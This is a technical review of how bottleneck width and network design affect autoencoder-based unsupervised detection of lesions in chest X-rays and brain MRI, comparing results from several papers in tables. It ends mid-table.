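
In their 2024 theory paper, Cai and colleagues make two propositions about bottleneck width. Their network takes images of 64 × 64 pixels. Four convolutional layers reduce each image to 1,024 numbers, and another layer turns these into a feature vector of $D$ = 1,024 numbers. The next layer compresses this vector to a latent vector of $d$ numbers, and the decoder mirrors these steps.

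Proposition 1 says that if $d < D/2$, the network cannot learn an identity mapping. The proof treats the layers on either side of the latent vector as matrices, $W^{(1)}$ of size $D \times d$ and $W^{(2)}$ of size $d \times D$. To copy every feature vector, they must satisfy

$$W^{(1)}W^{(2)} = I_{D \times D}$$

This gives $D^2$ equations in $2Dd$ unknown weights. Cai and colleagues conclude that no solution exists when there are more equations than unknowns, which happens when $d < D/2$.

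The conclusion is correct but could be stronger. Every output of the two layers is a combination of the $d$ rows of $W^{(2)}$, so the product has rank at most $d$, while the identity matrix has rank $D$. The two layers therefore cannot copy all feature vectors exactly for any $d$ below $D$, which in this network means any $d$ up to 1,023, not just up to 511.

The real layers are not purely linear, because they include batch normalization (a rescaling step) and ReLU, but the result still holds. By the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, any continuous function that turns 1,024 numbers into fewer gives the same output for at least two different inputs, and no decoder can then return both. No bottleneck width would let the network copy every possible image, because its convolutional layers first reduce 4,096 pixels to 1,024 numbers.

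A network can still copy a lesion. For example, with $D = 4$ and $d = 2$, a network could keep the first two features and set the other two to zero. This is far from an identity mapping, but it perfectly copies any lesion that changes only the first feature. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their network reconstructs some abnormal regions even when $d < D/2$.

They also found that the reconstruction error on RSNA chest X-rays fell as the width grew to 512 and then stopped falling, which they take as confirmation of the $D/2$ threshold. Since 512 has no special role in the rank argument, some other limit in the network probably explains the plateau. Even beyond 512, the error was lowest on the training images, higher on new normal images and highest on abnormal ones, so the network had not become an identity mapping.

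### The entropy argument

Proposition 2 describes the ideal latent vector in terms of information. The entropy $H(X)$ is the average number of bits needed to identify an image drawn from a collection, and the mutual information $I(X; Z)$ is the number of those bits that the latent vector $Z$ supplies. Writing $X_n$ for normal images and $X_a$ for abnormal ones, the proposition requires

$$I(X_n; Z) = H(X_n) \quad \text{and} \quad I(X_a; Z) = H(X_n)$$

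The latent vector should hold everything about the healthy anatomy and nothing about the lesion.

Suppose there are eight equally likely healthy brains, so that $H(X_n)$ is 3 bits. A disease can add a lesion to any of them, which makes sixteen possible images. A 3-bit code has eight values, and the network must use all of them to reconstruct the eight healthy brains. The decoder can therefore only output a healthy brain, whatever code a diseased scan gets. A 4-bit code has sixteen values, and training on healthy brains uses only eight. The loss doesn't constrain what the decoder outputs for the other eight, so it might output brains with lesions.

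But the 3-bit code does not guarantee that the autoencoder reconstructs the right healthy brain. The encoder was never trained on diseased scans, so if the second brain has a lesion, the encoder might give it the code of the fifth. The image score would then be high, but the residual map would show differences all over the brain, not only at the lesion.

The argument assumes, among other things, that disease is added to a healthy image and that the diseased scan still contains everything about the healthy version. This is reasonable for a small opacity in an otherwise normal lung, but less so for a tumor that destroys or displaces tissue, because the scan no longer shows exactly what was there before. The assumption fails completely for some image types. Cai and colleagues note in their *MedIAnomaly* benchmark that the abnormal images in a skin collection and a lymph-node collection belong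 to different categories from the normal ones, so they have no healthy version.

The length of the latent vector is only an indirect measure of how much information it carries. As Hanaoka, Nakao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quasi-Binarized Autoencoders*, a vector of real numbers can in principle carry unlimited information at any length, because a single number can have as many digits as needed. Networks do not easily learn such codes, so shortening the vector usually does reduce the information it carries.

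The practical advice from the proposition is to reduce the entropy of the latent vector whenever it exceeds that of the normal images. A developer who has only healthy scans cannot tell when this happens. A deterministic encoder cannot add information, so over healthy scans the entropy of the latent vectors never exceeds that of the scans. Any excess appears only with diseased scans.

Even a short latent vector can describe a lesion, since four numbers are enough to specify the position, radius and brightness of a round spot. If a network with a four-number bottleneck fails to reconstruct such a spot, the reason is that training on healthy images has given those numbers other meanings. Experiments are needed to determine whether this happens.

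### Detection at eight widths

Cai and colleagues trained their network at widths from 1 to 128 on four datasets: the two sets of chest X-rays, FLAIR slices from BraTS, and Brain Tumor, a public set of 2D brain MRI slices with 1,000 tumor-free training images. They trained each network for 250 epochs. The first four result columns give the image-level AUROC, and the last gives the pixel-level average precision on BraTS.

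| Width | RSNA | VinDr-CXR | Brain Tumor | BraTS images | BraTS pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.605 | 0.486 | 0.865 | 0.805 | 0.256 |
| 64 | 0.607 | 0.490 | 0.868 | 0.813 | 0.208 |
| 32 | 0.628 | 0.525 | **0.871** | 0.821 | 0.252 |
| 16 | 0.675 | 0.564 | 0.859 | **0.826** | 0.332 |
| 8 | 0.694 | 0.574 | 0.841 | 0.810 | **0.361** |
| 4 | **0.729** | **0.613** | 0.708 | 0.794 | 0.334 |
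| 2 | 0.675 | 0.605 | 0.473 | 0.772 | 0.300 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.594 | 0.366 | 0.728 | 0.359 |

As expected from the trade-off, AUROC on both sets of chest X-rays rose by more than 12 points as the width fell from 128 to 4, then declined at smaller widths. On the MRI sets, the best widths were larger, and AUROC hardly changed between 128 and 16. Below 16, it fell sharply on Brain Tumor and slowly on BraTS.

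Cai and colleagues attribute the difference to the amount of information in healthy images. MRI slices come from different heights in the brain, so a network must store the position of the slice as well as how the person differs from others. Chest X-rays all show the same view. The explanation is plausible, but they inferred the amount of information from the best bottleneck widths instead of measuring it, so the results cannot independently test the explanation.

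The best bottleneck width for BraTS also depended on the task. It was 16 for flagging whole slices and 8 for marking tumor pixels. The pixel results were too noisy to separate width 8 from width 1, with standard deviations across training runs of 0.079 and 0.051 respectively. At width 1, the network compresses each slice to a single number and can reconstruct little more than a typical slice, yet it marked tumor pixels about as well as the networks with other widths.

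The *MedIAnomaly* benchmark extends the experiment to three more collections, and only one follows the same pattern. Cai and colleagues detected glaucoma in retinal photographs best at width 4, with an AUROC of 0.833, compared with 0.760 at width 128. For photographs of skin, where ordinary moles are the normal class, AUROC rose with width, from 0.610 at width 1 to 0.758 at width 128. They suggest that other skin lesions look so different from moles that a longer latent vector helps the network reconstruct the moles but not the other lesions. For microscope images of lymph nodes, where the abnormal images contain cancer, AUROC stayed between 0.301 and 0.368 at every width.

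The benchmark also shows that the arrangement of the latent values matters, not just their number. When Cai and colleagues arranged 16 numbers as a 4 × 4 grid, with each number describing one part of the image, AUROC on Brain Tumor fell from 0.859 to 0.551. They also tested larger images, doubling the side to 128 pixels. With 16 numbers, AUROC on RSNA hardly changed, at 0.667. With the latent vector lengthened to 64 numbers, in proportion to the number of pixels, AUROC fell to 0.606, almost the same as with 64 numbers on the smaller images. In this test, the vector's absolute length affected AUROC much more than the compression ratio did.

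### Why some results fall below 0.5

Where AUROC falls below 0.5, something other than disease must be driving the ranking. On Brain Tumor, the likely cause is brightness. Cai and colleagues scored images by darkness alone, without a network, and reached an AUROC of 0.804, so tumor images in this set are darker on average. At width 1 the network cannot reproduce the differences between slices, and its squared errors tend to be larger where the image is bright. The brighter normal images then get higher scores, which would explain the AUROC of 0.366.

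The darkness may not come from the tumors. Some of the normal images come from a collection that supplied no tumor images, so the two classes may differ in how hospitals acquired or processed the scans.

The VinDr-CXR results at widths 128 and 64 are only slightly below 0.5. Bottlenecks this wide appear to let the network copy most abnormal findings about as well as healthy lungs, so differences in exposure or sharpness decide the ranking.

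Brightness explains little for the lymph-node images, since it gives an AUROC of only 0.521. The complexity bias that Finke and colleagues found in particle jets is a better candidate. Normal lymph nodes consist largely of small, densely packed cells, which are hard to reconstruct, and tumor tissue may be smoother. Cai and colleagues did not test this explanation, but the ranking stayed reversed at every width, which suggests that changing the bottleneck width would not correct it.

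### How fair was the comparison with other methods?

Cai and colleagues conclude that adjusting the bottleneck's width works better than more complicated ways of restricting the latent vector. They compared the plain autoencoder with a variational autoencoder, a network that rebuilds each latent vector from a memory of healthy ones, and a network trained to fill in masked patches.

| Method | RSNA | VinDr-CXR | Brain Tumor | BraTS images | BraTS pixels |
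|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, width 16 | 0.675 | 0.564 | 0.859 | 0.826 | 0.332 |
| Variational, width 16 | 0.679 | 0.564 | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.440 |
| Memory, width 16 | 0.696 | 0.569 | 0.826 | 0.639 | 0.228 |
| Masked patches, width 16 | 0.680 | 0.561 | 0.853 | 0.817 | 0.286 |
| Plain, best width for each set | 0.729 | 0.613 | 0.871 | 0.826 | 0.332 |

The comparison favors the plain autoencoder in two ways. Its width was chosen because it scored best on the labeled test images, including the diseased ones, and the other methods stayed at width 16. They might also have improved with a width chosen on the test set. At equal width, the plain autoencoder had no clear advantage on the chest X-rays.

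The plain network's claimed superiority holds only for whole images. On BraTS pixels, the variational autoencoder reached an average precision of 0.440, while the plain network reached 0.332 at width 16 and 0.361 at its best width. Cai and colleagues say that choosing the width from evaluation results is undesirable, and they leave a better method to future work.

### Better copies, worse detection

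Developers who have only healthy scans would naturally choose the network that best reconstructs new healthy scans. Senellart, Solal and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Mitigating the Reconstruction-Detection Trade-off in VAE-based Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, using FDG PET scans, which show how much glucose each part of the brain takes up. Alzheimer's disease lowers the uptake in certain regions.

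Senellart and colleagues trained twelve versions of a variational autoencoder on 545 scans from 302 healthy people. The versions combined a weight $\beta$ of 0.1, 1, 10 or 100 with a latent vector of 20, 64 or 256 numbers. They trained each version with five random seeds. The weight $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty on unlikely latent vectors. A larger $\beta$ limits the information in the latent vector even if its length stays the same.

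Real patients have no matching healthy scan, so they simulated the disease by lowering the uptake in 50 healthy test scans, at two levels of severity. This gave them a true healthy version of every diseased scan and an exact map of the altered voxels. Across the twelve versions, those that copied healthy scans best detected the simulated disease worst. They then compared several versions that all had 64 numbers in the latent vector. The results for the milder disease were:

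| Version | Error on healthy scans (× 10⁻³) | Error of pseudo-healthy reconstruction (× 10⁻³) | Ratio | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta$ = 1 | 1.14 | 1.66 | 1.48 | 0.48 |
| $\beta$ = 10 | 1.18 | 1.67 | 1.42 | 0.51 |
| $\beta$ = 30 | 1.24 | 1.70 | 1.38 | 0.53 |
| $\beta$ = 50 | 1.26 | 1.72 | 1.37 | 0.56 |
| $\beta$ = 50, cyclical | 1.22 | 1.64 | 1.35 | 0.56 |
| Sparse | 1.20 | 1.57 | 1.31 | 0.56 |

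The third column compares the network's output for a diseased scan with the same person's original healthy scan. Choosing $\beta$ by the error on healthy scans would select $\beta$ = 1, which has the lowest average precision.

Senellart and colleagues treat a ratio close to 1 as a sign that the network replaces disease with healthy tissue, but this overstates the evidence in the first four rows. As $\beta$ rose, the error of the pseudo-healthy reconstructions increased slightly, and the ratio fell only because the error on healthy scans grew faster. The rise in average precision from 0.48 to 0.56 is better evidence, although the standard deviations were about 0.03.

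The reconstructions improve in the last two rows. In the cyclical version, $\beta$ rises from zero to its maximum three times during training, so the network alternates between learning to copy and learning to compress. The sparse version adds noise in proportion to the size of each latent number, which makes the decoder rely less on unnecessary ones. It had the best results on the more severe disease too, with an average precision of 0.85 against 0.79 for $\beta$ = 1.

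They also trained the version with $\beta$ = 10 from 30 random seeds. The latent vectors of healthy and diseased scans were at least ten times as far apart as those of two healthy groups. The reconstructions of diseased scans were closest to healthy in the seeds where the healthy and diseased latent vectors were closest together. This agrees with the second proposition of Cai and colleagues, that a good encoder gives a diseased scan nearly the same latent vector as the healthy scan of the same person.

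The advantage disappeared when Senellart and colleagues tested real patients. They scored 50 people with Alzheimer's disease and 50 healthy people by their average residual, and every version had an AUROC between 0.806 and 0.81. Their evidence for the trade-off therefore comes from voxel-level results on simulated lesions. A patient-level average may be too coarse to show the difference, or the simulated disease may be easier to separate from healthy variation than the real disease.

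### Is a bottleneck necessary?

Yong and Brintrup (2022), in *Do autoencoders need a bottleneck for anomaly detection?*, argue that a bottleneck is unnecessary. They removed it either by making the latent vector at least as long as the input or by adding skip connections, which carry features from the encoder directly to the decoder. They tested on small images, tabular data and readings from industrial sensors. The table shows the AUROC of their plain autoencoders in the two image tests and the average over all their data and network types.

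| Test | Short vector | Short vector, skips | Long vector | Long vector, skips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs normal, house numbers abnormal | 0.686 | 0.816 | 0.692 | 0.820 |
| Clothing normal, handwritten digits abnormal | 0.986 | 0.912 | 0.976 | 0.858 |
| Average, all data and network types | 0.825 | 0.866 | 0.835 | 0.867 |

If networks without a bottleneck copied every input, the last three columns would be near 0.5. Yong and Brintrup suggest that the non-linear layers, the optimizer and the penalty on large weights are enough to prevent exact copying. They also cite experiments in which networks with long latent vectors reconstructed the nearest training example instead of the input. A network that does this would detect anomalies well.

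The image results are weaker evidence than they look, because those networks have a layer of only 100 units just before the latent vector. For the photographs, even the shortest latent vector was longer than that, at a tenth of the input's 3,072 values. Every version without skip connections therefore had the same effective bottleneck of 100 numbers, which probably explains why lengthening the latent vector changed the AUROC by only 0.006. Skip connections removed this limit, but they improved detection on one image test and worsened it on the other. The networks also trained for only 20 epochs, which may have been too few to learn to copy images accurately.

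The anomalies were also unlike disease, because a house number differs from a photograph of an animal in every part of the image, whereas a tumor changes a small region of an otherwise normal scan. Yong and Brintrup acknowledge that they have not proved that such networks never learn an identity mapping, and that one may be easy to learn on some data.

On medical images it can be easy. Hanaoka and colleagues built a large network with skip connections in which all information passes through special layers. Each layer squashes its values to between 0 and 1 and adds random noise:

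$$\tilde{z}_i = z_i + n_i, \qquad z_i \in [0, 1], \qquad n_i \sim \text{Laplace}(0, 1/\varepsilon)$$

More noise (a smaller $\varepsilon$) makes nearby values harder to tell apart, so each value carries less information. Regardless of the rest of the network, the 32,768 values together carry at most about 6,200 bits when $\varepsilon$ = 1 and 65,000 bits when $\varepsilon$ = 10. An uncompressed image of 128 × 128 pixels takes up 131,072 bits.

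With $\varepsilon$ = 1, the average AUROC over the seven *MedIAnomaly* collections was 0.805. With negligible noise, it fell to 0.590, and on BraTS and the retinal photographs it fell below 0.5. Half of the 32,768 values are at full resolution, one per pixel, so with so little noise nothing stops the network from copying the image. Only the amount of noise changed between the two settings, so the fall is good evidence that the limit on information was needed. These results are not directly comparable with those of Cai and colleagues, because the anomaly scores were computed using a network pretrained on ordinary photographs rather than pixel by pixel.

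Another constraint can take the place of a narrow bottleneck. When Hanaoka and colleagues trained the network to restore corrupted images, the average was 0.797 without a bottleneck and 0.828 with one. In *Differentiable Interval Bottlenecks for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Numerical Data* (2026), detection in tables of numbers levels off as the bottleneck widens from 5 to 300 units. The network copies normal rows better, but clipping within it keeps the error on outliers high. A network with neither a narrow bottleneck nor another effective constraint may still fail to copy anomalies, but developers can't rely on that.

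### Choosing a width without diseased scans

The error on healthy scans is a poor guide to width. On RSNA it kept falling up to a width of 512, while detection was best at 4. More precise methods for predicting the copying error have the same problem. Guo (2026), in *Training-Free Bottleneck Width Planning for Convolutional Autoencoders*, calculates the necessary width from the training images without training any network. For a linear code, the method finds the variance $\lambda_j$ along each direction, from largest to smallest, and keeps the fewest directions $c$ that leave at most a share $\delta$ of the total variance:

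$$\frac{\sum_{j > c} \lambda_j}{\sum_{j} \lambda_j} \le \delta$$

Guo applies this to patches of the image, so the network stores $c$ numbers for each patch. For two collections of chest X-rays reduced to 28 × 28 pixels, the predicted widths at $\delta$ = 1% were 272 and 384, close to the 272 and 400 that trained networks needed. However, Guo did not test disease detection, and these widths are far above the four numbers that worked best for Cai and colleagues on larger X-rays. In the example with four directions, the same 1% rule selects width 3, where the disease no longer contributes to the error.

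A fixed default width is safer. Averaged over the seven *MedIAnomaly* collections, AUROC is 0.690 at both width 8 and width 16, and choosing the best width for each collection from the test results would raise it to only 0.714. Losses on individual collections can be larger. Width 16 loses more than 5 points on RSNA, and a developer who chose width 4 because it worked on X-rays would lose 16 points on Brain Tumor.

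The best limit still varies between image collections when it is measured in bits. For Hanaoka and colleagues, the best setting ranged from $\varepsilon$ = 1 for the lymph-node images to 30 for BraTS, Brain Tumor and VinDr-CXR. Using one setting for all collections gave an average AUROC of 0.828, and using the best setting for each gave 0.847, but both choices relied on test images. VinDr-CXR did best with a loose limit in these experiments and with a very narrow bottleneck in those of Cai and colleagues, so the best limit depends on the network and the scoring rule as well as on the images.

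Developers can use simulated lesions, such as those in the PET study, to tune the bottleneck width without images from diseased patients, but the chosen width is best only for lesions like the simulated ones.

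## How network design changes what is copied

The width of the bottleneck limits how much information reaches the decoder. The rest of the design affects which information gets through and which images the decoder can produce from it, so two networks with latent vectors of the same length can differ greatly in how much disease they copy.

Results from separate papers do not reliably show which design is best. Mahé and colleagues found that the main families of network had largely overlapping scores, and that the studies differed too much in data, thresholds and scoring to show whether the networks caused the remaining differences. The main controlled evidence for brain MRI comes from Baur and colleagues, who trained many designs on the same scans, with the same encoder and decoder wherever possible.

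### One architecture, four test sets

Baur and colleagues adjusted the shared architecture by hand until it had a low error on healthy scans. They trained every design on scans of the same 110 healthy people and tested it on FLAIR scans from four groups of patients. Two groups, 45 patients with multiple sclerosis (MS) and 28 with brain tumors (26 in another part of the paper), were imaged on the same scanner as the healthy people. The others were the 30 patients of MSLUB and about 20 scans of five MS patients from a public challenge, MSSEG2015. The table gives the best possible Dice score for five designs.

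| Design | Tumors | MS, same scanner | MSLUB | MSSEG2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder, dense code | 0.299 | 0.389 | 0.271 | 0.185 |
| Plain autoencoder, spatial code | 0.295 | 0.231 | 0.154 | 0.106 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.441 | 0.469 | 0.323 | 0.257 |
| AnoVAEGAN (variational and adversarial) | 0.485 | 0.450 | 0.282 | 0.235 |
| f-AnoGAN (adversarial) | 0.447 | 0.489 | 0.283 | 0.342 |

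### Dense and spatial codes

A dense code is a list of numbers, each of which can depend on the whole slice. A spatial code keeps the layout of the image, so each number describes mainly one region. Baur's dense code had 128 numbers, while the spatial code was an 8 × 8 grid with 128 numbers in each cell, or 8,192 in total. Each cell corresponded to a square of 16 × 16 pixels, so the network had 128 numbers for every 256 pixels.

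A network with a spatial code only has to copy small patches to copy a lesion. A bright patch in the lesion may resemble healthy tissue from another part of the brain, and the decoder can combine such patches into arrangements that no healthy brain has. A dense code makes this harder because the network has to describe the whole slice with a few numbers, and it learned to do this from whole healthy slices.

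Spatial codes preserve fine detail, which is why an earlier paper from the same group favored them, but they also preserve lesions. On MSLUB, the spatial network's error was 23% lower than the dense network's on healthy voxels and 52% lower on lesions, so the lesions stood out less and the best Dice score fell from 0.271 with the dense network to 0.154 with the spatial one. On the tumor set, both errors fell by a little over half, and the two networks had almost the same Dice score.

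This comparison changes both the layout and the size of the code, because the spatial code had 64 times as many numbers. But layout matters by itself. In the *MedIAnomaly* benchmark, arranging the same 16 numbers as a grid made detection on Brain Tumor much worse.

Of Baur's findings, the advantage of dense codes over spatial ones has held up best. Ghorbel, Aldahdooh and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer based Models for Unsupervised Anomaly Segmentation in Brain MR Images*, repeated the comparison after training on scans of 574 healthy people from another collection. Average precision with a dense code of 512 numbers was 0.349 on BraTS and 0.130 on MSLUB, compared with 0.086 and 0.035 with a spatial code of 4,096 numbers. The dense code also did better on both sets when they placed each kind of code inside a transformer, a network that relates every patch of an image to every other patch.

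### Skip connections

Skip connections let fine detail reach the output without passing through the bottleneck, so they can also copy a lesion. The image tests by Yong and Brintrup contained no lesions.

Ghorbel and colleagues trained the same transformer with and without skip connections and tested both versions on lesions. The second column gives the structural similarity between healthy scans and their reconstructions, where 1 means identical.

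| Network | Similarity, healthy scans | Average precision, BraTS | Average precision, MSLUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer without skips | 0.899 | 0.072 | 0.037 |
| Transformer with skips | 0.996 | 0.509 | 0.021 |
| Plain autoencoder, dense code | 0.876 | 0.349 | 0.130 |

The network with skip connections copied healthy scans almost perfectly and had a higher average precision on tumors than the plain autoencoder, but it almost completely failed on MS lesions. The tumor result is not good evidence for claim 2, because Ghorbel and colleagues concede that none of their transformers replaced abnormal pixels with healthy-looking ones. The network may instead have copied everything but made the brightest areas slightly too dark, though they did not test this. Tumors are bright on FLAIR, so that would be enough to mark a large one even if the network had learned nothing about healthy anatomy.

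A basic transformer with no dense bottleneck, which kept 96 numbers for each of 256 patches, reproduced abnormal regions at their original brightness. Its average precision on BraTS was 0.122.

### The penalty in a variational autoencoder

The encoder of a variational autoencoder outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each latent number. During training, the network draws a random value from that distribution and passes it to the decoder. The loss adds a penalty to the reconstruction error, which for one latent number is

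$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2\right)$$

With $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$, the penalty is zero, but the number is pure noise, unrelated to the scan. With $\mu = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the number is precise, and the penalty is about 2.3. Training therefore favors precise numbers only for features that reduce the error on healthy scans by more than the penalty. The network has to describe a lesion using those features, so it is less likely to copy the lesion accurately. The noise also makes the decoder average over similar brains, which blurs its reconstructions.

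In Baur's comparison, the variational autoencoder had a higher Dice score than the plain one on all four test sets. Averaging 100 random reconstructions of each slice made almost no difference, so the advantage came from training rather than from randomness at test time. Replacing the single bell curve that its training penalty favors with a mixture of several raised the Dice score on tumors from 0.441 to 0.492, but lowered it on MSSEG2015 from 0.257 to 0.210 and changed little on the other two sets.

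Later results support the advantage for tumors only. On BraTS, a brain tumor dataset, Ghorbel and colleagues measured an average precision of 0.392 for the variational autoencoder and 0.349 for the plain one. On MSLUB, a multiple sclerosis dataset, the variational autoencoder did worse, scoring 0.086 compared with 0.130. In the *MedIAnomaly* benchmark, it was clearly better at marking tumor pixels but no better at flagging whole images.

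### Adversarial training

Adversarial training adds a second network, the discriminator, which learns to distinguish real healthy images from generated ones. The decoder learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. This makes reconstructions sharper and discourages the decoder from producing anything that does not occur in healthy scans, which supports claim 2. But the discriminator is trained only to recognize whether an image looks like a healthy brain, not whether it shows this patient's brain, so claim 1 can fail.

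Baur and colleagues tested two such designs. AnoVAEGAN adds a discriminator to a variational autoencoder. f-AnoGAN first trains a generator to turn random latent vectors into healthy images, then trains an encoder to find a suitable latent vector for a given scan. AnoVAEGAN gave the sharpest images but often changed the patient's anatomy. It scored higher than the variational autoencoder on tumors but lower on all three MS sets, because small lesions are easily lost among slight errors in the anatomy, while a large tumor can still stand out. f-AnoGAN preserved the shape of the brain better and had the highest score of any method on MSSEG2015.

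An adversarial network can also push the distribution of latent vectors toward a preset one. Baur and colleagues tried this with an autoencoder that was also trained to give a scan and its reconstruction similar latent vectors. The Dice score rose from 0.353 to 0.481 on tumors but fell on all three MS datasets.

Cai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Dual-distribution discrepancy with self-supervised refinement for anomaly detection in medical images*, reported a higher image-level AUROC for f-AnoGAN than for a plain autoencoder on all five collections they tested. The gain was 13 points on RSNA and 20 on VinDr-CXR, but only 3 on brain MRI. The discriminator may not account for all of the gain, because f-AnoGAN's encoder and decoder had more layers than the plain autoencoder's, and its original score compares features inside the discriminator as well as pixels.

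### Larger errors on healthy tissue, better detection

Baur and colleagues measured reconstruction error separately on healthy and abnormal voxels. The table shows their results for the tumor set, with each error divided by the corresponding error of the plain dense autoencoder.

| Design | Error on healthy voxels | Error on tumor voxels | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, spatial code | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.179 |
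| Plain, dense code | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.158 |
| Variational | 2.1 | 2.5 | 0.272 |
| AnoVAEGAN | 2.1 | 3.9 | 0.334 |
| f-AnoGAN | 3.0 | 3.8 | 0.349 |

On this set, networks with a larger reconstruction error on healthy voxels tended to segment tumors better. Baur and colleagues suggest that a network that copies well also copies tumors, while one that copies poorly replaces them with a rough version of healthy tissue. The larger error on healthy voxels is a side effect and does not itself help. AnoVAEGAN had about the same error on healthy voxels as the variational autoencoder but segmented tumors better because its error on tumors was larger.

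The relationship did not hold on the other test sets. On the MS patients from the same scanner and on MSLUB, detection improved with the error on lesions but was only weakly related to the error on healthy voxels. On MSSEG2015, where contrast was poor, neither error predicted detection well. On the first three sets, the best predictor was how far apart the distributions of healthy and abnormal residuals were. This finding amounts to claim 3, and a developer cannot measure that separation without diseased scans.

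Baur and colleagues also tested the larger networks that the original papers had used. The larger variational autoencoders were only about as good as the small shared one, apparently because networks with more parameters also reconstruct large tumors better.

### Codebooks and memories

A vector-quantized autoencoder (VQ-VAE) learns a fixed-size list of vectors, called a codebook, and replaces the encoder's output for each part of the image with the closest entry. If the code is an 8 × 8 grid and the codebook has 256 entries, each cell carries at most 8 bits and the whole code at most 512. The network learns the entries from healthy scans, but it can still reconstruct a lesion, and so miss it, if some combination of entries represents the lesion well.

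In experiments by Ghorbel and colleagues, the VQ-VAE had an average precision of 0.255 on BraTS, below the plain dense autoencoder's 0.349. On MSLUB, its average precision of 0.244 was the highest of all the networks they trained, though its best Dice score was almost the same as the plain autoencoder's.

A second network can address the problem of unusual combinations by estimating how likely each entry is, given the others. Ghorbel and colleagues cite a system by Pinaya and colleagues that uses a transformer for this and reached a Dice score of 0.431 on BraTS. Using the likelihoods to mask the residual map raised the score to 0.476, and reading the code in several orders raised it to 0.759. Ghorbel and colleagues warn that these scores are not directly comparable with their own because the system was trained on different data.

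A memory-augmented autoencoder (MemAE) stores a list of typical latent vectors $m_1, m_2, \dots$ learned from healthy images. It uses the encoder's output only to look up the most similar ones, and the decoder receives their weighted average:

$$\tilde{z} = \sum_j w_j m_j$$

Mixing several stored vectors can reproduce an anomaly. Suppose the memory contains the three-pixel images (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the abnormal image is (1, 1, 0). The closest single item gives a squared error of 1, but an equal mixture gives (0.5, 0.5, 0), with an error of 0.5. For this reason, the network in *Proxy-bridged Image Reconstruction Network for Anomaly Detection in Medical Images* (2021) retrieves only the nearest item. However, using a single item worsens the reconstruction of a healthy image that lies between two stored patterns.

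The original tests, in *Memorizing Normality to Detect Anomaly* (2019), used ordinary images, with one class at a time treated as normal and the others as anomalies. On handwritten digits, average AUROC was 0.975 with the memory and 0.964 for a variational autoencoder. On small photographs, the averages were 0.609 and 0.573. Forcing the network to use only a few memory items raised the average by just 0.003 in both tests.

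On medical images, the advantage of adding a memory disappeared. In 2023, Cai and colleagues tested the same autoencoder with and without a memory, and the effect of the memory on AUROC ranged from a gain of 1.1 points on RSNA to a loss of 2.3 on brain MRI. In the later *MedIAnomaly* benchmark, the memory made detection on BraTS slices much worse. A likely reason is that healthy brain slices vary continuously in position and anatomy, and a limited set of stored patterns cannot represent that variation well.

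### Slices or whole volumes

Most networks in the review by Mahé and colleagues process one 2D slice at a time, so they cannot use neighboring slices to tell, for example, whether a bright spot is part of a normal structure that continues above and below it. A 3D network can, and its bottleneck is also tighter in practice, because a latent vector of 128 numbers has to describe the whole head instead of one slice. This leaves less room to encode a lesion, but also less for healthy detail.

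The main drawback of working in 3D is that it leaves fewer training examples. In *Unsupervised Pathology Detection*, Lagogiannis, Meissen and colleagues (2023) extracted about 90,000 slices from scans of 652 healthy people. A 3D network would have had only a few scans per person to learn from, unless it worked on smaller blocks.

Baur and colleagues expected 3D networks to do better because they have more context, but tested only 2D networks and used the third dimension only to clean up the residuals. The studies in Mahé's review that used 3D networks differed in too many other ways to show whether the third dimension helped.

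### Restoration

A lesion can change the latent vector enough to alter the reconstruction of healthy tissue elsewhere, which causes false alarms. To avoid this, *Unsupervised Lesion Detection via Image Restoration with a Normative Prior* (Chen, You and colleagues, 2020) uses restoration, which starts from the patient's own scan and changes it step by step until it looks healthy.

Write $Y$ for the scan and $X$ for the image being restored. At the start, $X = Y$. The program then looks for the $X$ that maximizes

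$$\text{ELBO}(X) - \lambda \lVert X - Y \rVert_{TV}$$

A variational autoencoder is trained to maximize the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which is high when the network can rebuild the image $X$ accurately from a likely latent vector. At each restoration step, the program calculates how a small change in each pixel would affect the total and moves all the pixels slightly in the direction that increases it. After 500 steps, the lesion map is the difference between the original image $Y$ and the restored image.

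The second term limits the changes by penalizing their total variation (TV), which is the sum of the differences between neighboring pixels in the change $X - Y$. Along a single row, darkening four adjacent pixels by 0.3 gives a TV of 0.6, because the change has only two edges, while darkening four separate pixels by 0.3 gives 2.4. The program therefore tends to change one connected area, such as a lesion, and leave scattered healthy detail alone.

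The weight $\lambda$ can be set without diseased scans. Chen and colleagues restored the scans of 52 healthy people with different values of $\lambda$ and chose the value that changed the scans least, since a healthy scan should need no restoration.

The unsupervised networks were trained on T1 and T2 scans of 600 healthy people. On T2 scans of tumors, restoration with a variational autoencoder had an AUROC of 0.80, while the one-pass methods had between 0.65 and 0.70. With a threshold set to allow 5% false positives on healthy scans, restoration had a Dice score of 0.36, compared with at most 0.19 for the one-pass methods and 0.85 for a supervised network. The comparison is not fully controlled, because the one-pass networks had different architectures and image sizes.

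Baur and colleagues removed this problem by using the same trained variational autoencoder both ways. The table gives the average precision.

| Method | Tumors | MS, same scanner | MSLUB | MSSEG2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 0.272 | 0.399 | 0.234 | 0.139 |
| Restoration | 0.441 | 0.454 | 0.275 | 0.202 |

On the tumor set, restoration lowered the error on healthy voxels by 18% and raised it on tumors by 30%, as intended. On the MS sets, the error rose slightly on healthy voxels, but it also rose on lesions. Restoration also raised the average precision of a variational network with a spatial code from 0.096 to 0.295 on the MS patients from the same scanner, though a similar network with a dense code reached 0.453.

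Restoration achieves this gain but takes longer than ordinary reconstruction, which needs only one pass through the network. Restoring one slice took several seconds, and a whole scan took minutes. Restoration also depends on the network's model of healthy images. If the ELBO of a diseased scan is already high, restoration is unlikely to remove the lesion.

### The same designs on other scans

Lagogiannis and colleagues retested the three methods that did best in Baur's comparison and the transformer with skip connections. They trained on T1 and T2 scans of healthy people and tested on scans of tumors and strokes from other datasets. The table gives the pixel-level average precision, with the result for random scores in the last row.

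| Method | Tumors, T2 | Tumors, T1 | Strokes, T1 |
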